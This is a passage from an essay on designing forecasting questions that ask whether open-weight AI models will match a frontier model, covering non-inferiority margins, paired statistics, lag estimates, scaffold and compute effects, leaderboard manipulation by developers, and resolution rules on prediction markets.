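If "comparable" means "not significantly different", the challenger that trails by 14 points passes even though the one that trails by only 2 points fails. This definition gives a developer who wants to announce that its model has caught up an incentive to run a short test, on which even a large gap may not be statistically significant.

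Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that at this size even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant. For example, *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on matching English and Korean puzzles and found a significant gap between the languages for four of 12 models. But none of those gaps was larger than 4.8 points, well within the 10 points the study had allowed.

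### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical researchers have a better method, the non-inferiority trial. A new drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects doesn't have to work better than the old one, as long as it isn't unacceptably worse. Researchers therefore set the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, then test whether the real loss is smaller. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts this method to predictive models, for cases where the challenger has a practical advantage such as lower cost. Open-weight models often have such an advantage, since people can run them privately and modify them.

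Let *d* be the challenger's score minus the comparator's, and let *Δ* be the margin. The tester calculates a 90% interval for *d*, and then:

- the challenger is non-inferior if the lower end of the interval is above −*Δ*;
- the two models are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −*Δ* and +*Δ*.

A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. A non-inferiority test uses only the lower side, so a challenger that is really worse by the full margin has about a 5% chance of passing. Some guides, including *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, use a 95% interval, which halves that risk.

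Under this method, a small test makes the challenger less likely to count as comparable. The interval from a small test is wide, so its lower end will probably fall below −*Δ* even if the models are equally good. This gives a developer who wants to show that its model is comparable a reason to run a larger test.

#### One result, two verdicts

Suppose that a challenger scores 78% and the comparator 80% on 500 questions, and that the margin is 5 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap is

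SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* ),

where *p* and *q* are the two scores as fractions and *n* is the number of questions. Here it comes to 2.6 points. The 90% interval is *d* ± 1.645 × SE, which runs from −6.2 to +2.2. The lower end is below −5, so the challenger hasn't shown that it is non-inferior.

But both models answered the same questions, and the calculation ignored that. Suppose that 370 questions defeated neither model and 80 defeated both. Those 450 questions say nothing about which model is better. The other 50 do, and the comparator alone solved 30 of them while the challenger alone solved 20. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 20, the paired standard error is

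SE = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*,

or 1.4 points. The interval shrinks to between −4.3 and +0.3, so the challenger passes. Its score hasn't changed, and neither has the comparator's.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. If a test happens to include many of them, both scores drop and the gap stays about the same. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brings these methods together for language models and advises developers to publish the paired difference and its standard error alongside the scores. Later work by Wang, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful than an unpaired one.

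Both formulas assume the questions are independent. They often aren't, for example when ten questions concern the same passage, or when an evaluator asks each question ten times and counts each answer as a separate result. *evalci* cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can then be more than three times the simple one. If the paired error above were only twice as large, the interval would run from −6.6 to +2.6 and the challenger would fail again.

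#### How many questions a margin needs

If two equally good models disagree on a tenth of the questions, a paired test needs about 250 questions to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 5-point margin. A 2-point margin requires about 1,550, because the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for equivalence tests on twelve kinds of benchmark. It also finds that the number depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are.

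Many benchmarks in this field are much too small for a tight margin. CAISI's versions of three mathematics contests have 30, 55 and 58 problems. A single problem on the smallest is worth 3.3 percentage points.

#### When to set the margin

Whoever sets the margin has to do so before seeing the results, or they can choose the number that gives the verdict they want. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that US regulators require this for drug trials. It registered its own margin of 2 points in advance and recommends a smaller one to anyone for whom a wrong action would be much worse than a review.

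*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed programming models on 542 tasks, discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen. It reports that every verdict would be the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, and a margin of 2 or 4 points, which would have been equally natural, might have changed the verdict on at least one model.

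*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that its data support. In the paired example above, that would be 4.3 points. A forecasting site could ask people to predict this number instead of a Yes or No, so the question writer wouldn't have to defend a particular margin. A Yes-or-No question still needs a margin, which should reflect what users would notice or care about.

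### Why 5 points can be a little or a lot

A gap of 10 points means different things at different places on the scale. A model that improves from 45% to 55% goes from 55 failures in every hundred tasks to 45. One that improves from 85% to 95% goes from 15 failures to 5, so it has eliminated two-thirds of them. The log odds of success, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), capture this difference:

| Scores | Gap in points | Gap in log odds | Odds of success multiply by |
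|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 10 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 85% and 95% | 10 | 1.21 | 3.4 |

Costa found some evidence that leads measured in log odds are also more consistent from one benchmark to another. The six models whose 10-point leads on MMLU became 13-point leads on MMLU-Pro had nearly the same leads on both when measured in log odds (a slope of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match). Six models are too few to rule out a slope of 0.8 or 1.15, and Costa does not call log odds the one correct scale.

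#### A 7-point margin that became easy to meet

Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* asks people to bet play money on whether, at the end of 2026, the best open-weight model will score at most 7% below the best model of any kind on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of expert-level science questions. A gap of exactly 7% counts as a Yes and 7.1% as a No, and a worked example makes it clear that "7%" means percentage points. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 59.4 and the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 51.1, so the gap of 8.3 points would have meant a No.

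The 7-point allowance became more generous as scores rose. At the start, the leader scored 59.4, so an open-weight model on the threshold would have scored 52.4, and the leader's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly would have been 1.3 times as high. With a leader at 95.5, the threshold is 88.5 and the leader's odds are 2.8 times as high. One trader pointed out that the forecasting question would almost always resolve Yes if the benchmark saturated, and suggested using an average of leading benchmarks instead. The question's author replied that "leading benchmark" was too ambiguous.

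CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the open-weight GLM-5.2 a score of 91.4 on GPQA Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 95.5. The 4.1-point gap easily satisfies Manifold's criteria. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of porting software, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. A Yes on the GPQA question would not reflect that 36-point gap.

GLM-5.2 would also have failed a formal non-inferiority test with the same margin. CAISI's standard errors for the two GPQA scores are 2.0 and 1.5 points, so if the results are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −8.2 to 0 points. A paired analysis might have narrowed the interval enough for GLM-5.2 to pass, but it requires the results for each question.

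Log odds are only a partial solution, because they exaggerate tiny differences near the top. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log odds, more than a rise from 45% to 55% does, though on a short test it may reflect one badly written question. A perfect score, such as the one CAISI recorded for GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME, has infinite log odds. If other benchmarks cover the field, it is better to avoid those on which the comparator already scores near the maximum.

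### Gaps measured in months

A question can also measure the gap in months, which are easier to interpret than points on an index and are what matters for some purposes. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the lag is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download hacking abilities that only closed models have today.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a question of this kind in 2024, and someone later copied it to a prediction market as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*. The answer is the time between the release of the best open-weight model in 2027 and the release of the earliest closed model that matched it, meaning the closed model's average score was at least as high across a diverse range of benchmarks. Carlini put the delay at a steady 24 months or so,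 from GPT-4 to Llama 3 405B. It was closer to 16 months by the question's rule for dating releases, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Llama 3 405B in July 2024.

The rule is also ambiguous about which closed model to count back to. On Epoch AI's general index in May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), which was then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if measured against a model it had overtaken, and five months behind if measured against one that was still ahead. Carlini's formula uses a closed model at least as good as the open one, which suggests a lag of five months. But the definition of "matched" requires a system to score at least as high as the closed model, which suggests eight.

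#### Current estimates

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly drawing random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculating the index for each sample. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

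CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro because it performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI estimates capability much like Epoch does, but gives every task the same slope and weights its five fields equally. By July, according to its assessment of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Other estimates cover a single field or use a different index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry, uses Epoch's separate index for cybersecurity. Another entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* covers a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer with the username yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index.

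| Source | Date (2026) | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
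| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

#### Why the estimates differ

The gap between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight has at least three causes. The first is the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch's rule is a version of "not significantly different", so, as described above, noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, its estimate of the lag rose from four months to six.

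The two organisations also used different tests. CAISI included benchmarks that developers can't see, such as PortBench, while Epoch ranks only models with enough public results. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Epoch and CAISI also measured different models. Epoch's average used whichever open-weight model was best each day. CAISI's eight-month figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, which had no index score in Epoch's table. CAISI's later figure for GLM-5.2, six months, equals Epoch's stricter figure. This suggests that the two would mostly agree if they used the same rule, but two numbers are weak evidence.

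The estimates don't establish whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, whereas in Epoch's figures the gap appears larger in cybersecurity. UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven behind on long simulated attacks, though AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

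New releases also change the answer quickly. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in June, and CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3 a month later. The choice of developer matters too. Raschka's December count puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

#### Months and points can disagree

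How big a gap in quality a lag in months represents depends on how fast the frontier moves. If closed models gain one point a month on some index, open-weight models that lag by four months are 4 points behind. If closed models speed up to two points a month, the same lag becomes a gap of 8 points, so users could see the difference in quality double while the lag stays at four months.

Epoch's own figures look inconsistent for a related reason. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, yet Epoch's lag is four months. This is partly because the 8-point gap is a direct comparison of estimated scores, while the four-month lag is based on the more lenient rule.

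A model with a short lag can also score far below the best model. yaroslavvb got a lag of 3.4 months by comparing GLM-5.2, which scored 51 points, with GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Comparisons over several years are also difficult because no single set of benchmarks suits every period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark belongs to the era in which it was designed. yaroslavvb applies a current index to models from 2023 and acknowledges that they score so low that their order is mostly noise.

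### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 and announced that its performance on reasoning tasks was comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released that version of o1 the month before. Many people agreed at the time. Epoch AI's newsletter described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and a trader on Carlini's question wrote that it matched o1 "or at least comes close".

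Epoch's later scores are consistent with the claim. In May 2026, its index gave o1 a score of 142.8 (interval 139.8 to 148.7) and DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 a score of 142.2 (interval 139.2 to 148.2). The gap of 0.6 points was not significant, and it was tiny compared with the usual gap of 7 or 8 points between open-weight and closed models. But each interval is about 9 points wide, so these scores alone don't rule out that R1 was more than, say, 2 points worse than o1.

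They also describe an updated model, released in May, five months after o1. Its score supports a lag of about five months. That score is only indirect evidence for the one-month lag that DeepSeek's announcement implied, since the January model was probably weaker.

In September 2025, CAISI tested several DeepSeek models, including the updated R1, and NIST, its parent agency, reported that they lagged behind the best American models. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's claim about o1, which was no longer among the best by then. Cloutier and colleagues make the more relevant objection that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open-weight models can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's products popular. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 could equal o1 on reasoning tests without being as useful at work. DeepSeek's claim therefore holds up reasonably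 well for the tasks the company named, but readers who took it to mean that R1 could replace o1 everywhere read too much into it.

### The margin for GPT-6.2 Astra

The question about GPT-6.2 Astra will use a one-sided margin of 5 percentage points in each of the five fields. An open-weight model passes a field if its score is no more than 5.0 points below Astra's, before rounding. The question will not use a lag in months because it already has a fixed comparator and a deadline.

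The rule compares scores directly and doesn't require a non-inferiority test. A formal test would be better evidence, but these benchmarks are too small for one. On PortBench, CAISI's standard error for a strong model is about 2.6 points. If an open-weight model were as good as Astra and the results were independent, it would have about a 39% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Its chance of passing the simpler rule is about 91%. A model that is 10 points worse would have a 9% chance of passing the simpler rule. Pairing the results by task would improve the formal test, but a resolver with only the published totals can't do that.

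A five-point threshold is larger than most of the noise and much smaller than the gaps that would matter to users. Under this threshold, GLM-5.2 would have been comparable to GPT-5.5 in CAISI's July results on FrontierScience, where it trailed by 4.5 points, but not on CTF-Archive-Diamond or PortBench, where it trailed by 31 and 36 points.

The margin is most lenient in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. If GPT-6.2 Astra does the same, a challenger could pass with 93%, an error rate three and a half times as high. But the set has only about 50 problems, so the difference would be two problems, and under a stricter margin a single problem could decide the question.

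## Writing test conditions, score sources and rules for benchmark changes

A 5-point margin can show whether two models are comparable only if both took the same test under the same conditions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks. The model solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. These scores differ by 9.5 points, which exceeds the margin even though the model is the same.

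### What goes into a score

Costa puts everything that a score depends on into one equation:

*Y* = *h*<sub>*b*,*v*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*m*,*t*</sub>; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*.

Here *Y* is the score, *θ* is the model's ability, and *h* describes how the benchmark turns that ability into a score.

| Symbol | Meaning | What a question writer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| *m*, *t* | The model and the date of the test | Which release counts, and by when someone has to test it |
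| *b*, *v* | The benchmark and its version | What happens if a new version appears |
| *p* | The protocol, such as prompts, tools and scaffold | Whether both models get the same one |
| *r* | The computing budget | How many tokens and attempts each model gets |
| *j* | The judge, which can be a program, a person or another model | Who marks the answers, and with which answer key |
| *ε* | Chance | How wide the margin has to be |

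Costa uses the equation for bookkeeping and doesn't estimate its parts, but the equation shows that a fair comparison of two models requires the same benchmark, version, protocol, budget and judge. The gap between their scores then comes from ability and chance. If any of those conditions differs, a resolver can't tell how much of the gap is due to that difference.

The date matters because a company can change a model without renaming it. According to SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after announcing it in June. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with new safety filters, which are less accurate on some harmless programming requests, so a programming score from June might not describe the July model. The judge matters too. Costa cites evidence that the same replies can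 get different scores when a different language model marks them.

### Scaffolds

The two scores for Opus 4.5 aren't an isolated case. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also cites independent tests on SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The choice of scaffold can even determine whether a model solves anything at all. *SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well models find software vulnerabilities, tried two Chinese models with a neutral scaffold and with their developers' own:

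| Scaffold | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Kimi K2.6 used its tools more often with the neutral scaffold but solved fewer tasks, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. *SWE-Test* acknowledges that two comparisons are too few to establish a general rule. But if developers train their models to work with their own software, a test with a neutral scaffold will understate what a user with that software could get from an open-weight model.

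Other evidence suggests that scaffolds have less effect on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models with three scaffolds on all 642 of its tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, varied by 27 points between scaffolds, but it tested only 15 tasks. The gap is therefore four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two of them.

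The effect probably depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds on the same tasks, with values near 1 indicating agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where models must reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they must carry out tasks on websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The paper recommends using several scaffolds when comparing the models themselves. A test that compares finished products should measure the model and scaffold together.

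Results can depend heavily on the scaffold even when the other test conditions are fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, requires five attempts per task and forbids entrants to change its time, processor or memory limits. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) still found large differences between entries that used the same model with different scaffolds.

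### Attempts and computing budget

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts repeated attempts at a task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, its average score is 30%, but it solves 83% of the tasks at least once. An open-weight model with a reported score of 83% would look far better than a closed model with a reported score of 30%, even if the two were equally good.

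The computing budget is harder to standardise, because many published tests stop models before they have finished improving. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks for UK AISI. They gave the models far more tokens than usual:

| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in the experiment |
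|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million |
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million |

A model could also submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one version of the experiment, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right. In the other, it was told only that the tester had saved the answer.

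On FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the hacking tests, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Allowing models to resubmit raised scores on every benchmark. Telling a model whether its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, where it could use that feedback to keep searching.

Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a low limit can understate their lead. In a question about catching up, a low limit could make a weaker open-weight model look closer to GPT-6.2 Astra than it is. The size of that effect is uncertain because the experiment included no open-weight models and only 12 FrontierMath problems. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets.

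A question writer can't make an evaluator test models under particular conditions. If a question requires a limit of ten million tokens per task and no evaluator uses that limit, the question can't be resolved. Accepting the source's usual conditions is more practical, provided that they are the same for both models being compared.

### Whose scores to use

Developers know how to get the best out of their own models and usually publish scores on release day, but they also choose which benchmarks and settings to report. Independent evaluators are more likely to treat models alike, but they may take months to test a model or never test it. A good example of independent evaluation is CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Costa singles out for combining controlled scaffolds and token budgets with tasks that developers hadn't seen.

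The two kinds of source can give different answers. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* asked traders about the best AI system on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, such as which company had developed it. In November, the question's creator was unsure whether to use Epoch AI's test, which used a weaker scaffold, or the highest score anyone had reported. A trader had assumed the latter. If the two sources disagreed, the creator planned to have someone uninvolved guess which model was best. The market resolved on 1 January in favour of a GPT model from OpenAI, but for most of the time it was open, traders didn't know which measurement would decide it.

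A source order prevents this. It ranks the sources, and the resolver uses the first one that has the necessary scores. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks writers whether they want to forecast a particular source or the "true answer". Metaculus assumes the second unless the writer stresses otherwise, and in that case it expects the question to list fallback sources. When a question compares two models, the resolver has to use the first source that has scores for both. Otherwise the resolver could take Astra's score from one evaluator and the challenger's from another that used a different scaffold.

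#### How developers can influence Arena

Public leaderboards are convenient sources of scores because anyone can read them. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few large companies had advantages over everyone else.

The main issue was private testing, which let companies enter several unreleased variants of a model, see their ratings and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one company's model appeared in second place after 27 private tests.

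Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single entry. Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

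Large companies also received more data. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while the highest figure for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Visitors' requests can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open-weight models were more likely to be dropped this way, which makes their ratings less reliable.

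Arena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that the size of the simulated boost depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. They estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and ArenaHard relies on a language model rather than human voters. The operators did promise to label a rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

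The operators are right that the gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its best result. Even the operators' lower estimate of the advantage, 11 points, could easily decide which company is first, because four models fell within the 17-point gap between the identical copies. The estimate therefore matters for some forecasts, although no user would notice the difference between winning 51.6% of votes and winning 50%.

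Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics, as they disclosed, worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate. That doesn't show that the ratings favour customers, but a question writer should prefer a source that doesn't sell services to the companies it ranks.

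### How a benchmark changes before the deadline

Benchmarks can change within a year, so the version named in a question may refer to something different, or to nothing, by the time the resolver looks it up.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the score without improving the ability. LiveBench, a collection of tests that includes programming, regularly rewrites its questions to prevent this, but scores from June and December then come from different tests. Answers can also leak through the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds shows models worked examples that overlap with the test. Private tasks, such as CAISI's PortBench, offer better protection, but only their owner can run them.

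*Wrong answer keys* become a bigger problem as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers had first counted as wrong because of errors in the human solutions, which the model had found.

Such errors can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. Suppose the answer key for a 50-problem test has three wrong answers. Astra solves all 50 problems but gets credit for 47, or 94%. A challenger solves 45, none of them among those three, and gets 90%. The recorded gap is 4 points, so the challenger passes, although the real gap is 10. Grading software can also fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds used a different copy of a standard programming tool than the grader did. In 13 trials, this mismatch crashed the grader after the model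 had rebuilt part of the software.

*Saturation* has already affected METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate), and FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearly saturated. Evaluators have less reason to keep running a saturated benchmark, which can lead to *abandonment*, meaning that nobody tests new models on it any more. A renamed benchmark can also look abandoned. Contracts that depend on the same leaderboard refer to it as LMSYS Chatbot Arena, LMArena or Arena, and a resolver who reads the name literally might decide that LMSYS Chatbot Arena no longer exists.

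#### What a new version does to a threshold

New versions cause the most trouble for questions with a fixed threshold, because the old number has no agreed equivalent on the new scale. Costa tested how well METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1 convert into each other by fitting the line

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* × log₂(old horizon).

If *β* is 1, every model's horizon changes by the same factor, and a threshold can change by that factor too. Costa estimated *β* at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. By this estimate, if one model's horizon is four times as long as another's on version 1.0, it would be about 5.3 times as long on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.9 times.

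The interval is wide because only seven systems had results on both versions. Leaving out one system at a time moved the estimate between 1.126 and 1.275. With seven systems, a departure from 1 must be about 25% for the method to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure as reliably would take 31 shared systems for METR and 23 for a link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Costa assumes that the new systems would be as noisy and as spread out as the old ones. Considerably fewer could be enough if they were chosen to cover a wider range of scores.

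Few evaluators retest that many old models, so a question writer shouldn't count on a reliable conversion. Other sources can't easily make up for the lack of one. In Costa's record, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's programme, and an error in its method would affect all 52. A question that names a comparator can avoid the problem more simply by requiring scores for both models on the same version.

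### How real questions deal with these changes

#### The AI Digest survey

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a survey that the organisation created with AI Digest. Two of the survey's questions depend on measures that were likely to change during the year, and the prediction market Manifold copied the rules for those questions.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the most recent official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method or its benchmarks. If the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The rules mention 37 benchmarks and Epoch now lists 41, so the benchmarks have changed at least once. Most of the answers are 5-point ranges, so a modest revision could change the result. Forecasters have to predict both how good the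 best model will be and whether the resolver will think a revision needs correcting.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* switches to an updated set of tasks if the new set is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty" at each task length. An update can change the answer even if the models stay the same. One trader pointed out that version 1.1 raised the measured horizons of models from late 2025. A higher starting point makes growth in 2026 look slower and the doubling time longer.

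The rule for this question would give an answer even if METR stopped publishing, so the question would not have to be annulled (cancelled without a Yes or No). Another trader calculated that the answer would then be 3.7 months, based on the seven record-setting models from the year up to the release of Claude Opus 4.6. But that result would mostly describe progress in 2025.

Both questions also limit test conditions. A tester can't let an AI system submit several answers and automatically keep the best one unless people get the same advantage. The system's computing power can't cost more than paying people to do the same work. To calculate this limit, the resolver ranks the tasks by how much it would cost to pay people to do them, then adds up the costs of the cheapest ones, counting as many tasks as the system solved. For each unsolved task, the resolver adds the cost of the most expensive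 task in that group.

Suppose that paying people to do ten tasks would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and that the system solves six. The cheapest six cost $210 in total, and the four unsolved ones add $60 each, so the limit is $450. This is a sensible way to decide whether AI is economically useful. But for an index of 37 benchmarks, probably nobody will know what it would cost to pay people for every task, and a rule that sets equal token limits is much easier to check.

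#### Contracts on LiveBench

Betting sites have less room for discretion, because traders want to know exactly when they will be paid. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer contracts on which company has the best programming model on LiveBench. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* and Polymarket's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31* use the same score, the "coding average", but differ in other ways:

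| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Time of reading (US Eastern) | 10:00 AM | 12:00 PM |
| If two companies tie | They share the payment | The first in alphabetical order wins |
| If there is no score to read | Kalshi decides the payment under its rulebook | The contract stays open until the site returns |

If LiveBench added a new model at 11 AM on a day when contracts on both sites ended, the contracts could resolve to different winners. Kalshi explicitly ignores any revision made after it checks the scores. This makes the payment final, but a grading error counts if nobody corrects it before the check.

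The list of possible answers can matter more than these details. In August 2026, SUN MEDIA reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. A model that Abacus.AI had made by modifying the open-weight Kimi K3 came fifth with 82.47. Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI, and if a company not on the list wins, all nine contracts become worthless. The modified model scored about a point higher than Kimi K3, so anyone writing a question about open-weight models has to specify whether such versions count.

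#### Contracts on Arena

Arena can adjust its ratings for the length and formatting of replies, a setting called style control. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* uses ratings with style control off, while its *Which company has top AI model end of June style control on* uses ratings with it on. A model that owes its popularity to long, well-formatted replies could win under the first contract and lose under the second. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a renamed model still counts as the same model, and ties on rank are broken by rating, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date.

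The biggest difference is in the fallback clause, the rule for when a source changes or disappears. If Arena closes permanently, Polymarket's contract on the best company at the end of 2026 uses "another resolution source", without naming one. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves No in the same situation. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model* resolves No if there is still no score at the end of the seventh day after the model's release.

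These clauses affect what a forecaster should enter. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 60% chance of reaching the rating and sees an independent 5% chance that Arena will close first. If closure means No, the right forecast is 57%. If closure means annulment, it is 60%, because the forecast will count only if Arena survives. If closure means switching to an unnamed substitute, the forecaster has to guess which site Polymarket would choose and how its scores compare. A clause that resolves No is the clearest of the three, but the answer then depends partly on whether Arena stays open. This distortion is small at 5% but would be serious for a benchmark that might well lose its funding.

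### The finished question for GPT-6.2 Astra

The question about GPT-6.2 Astra can now have complete criteria:

> **By 31 December 2027, will an open-weight model have performance comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra?**
>
> This question resolves Yes if a single open-weight model, released by 31 December 2027, scores no more than 5.0 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on every one of these benchmarks:
>
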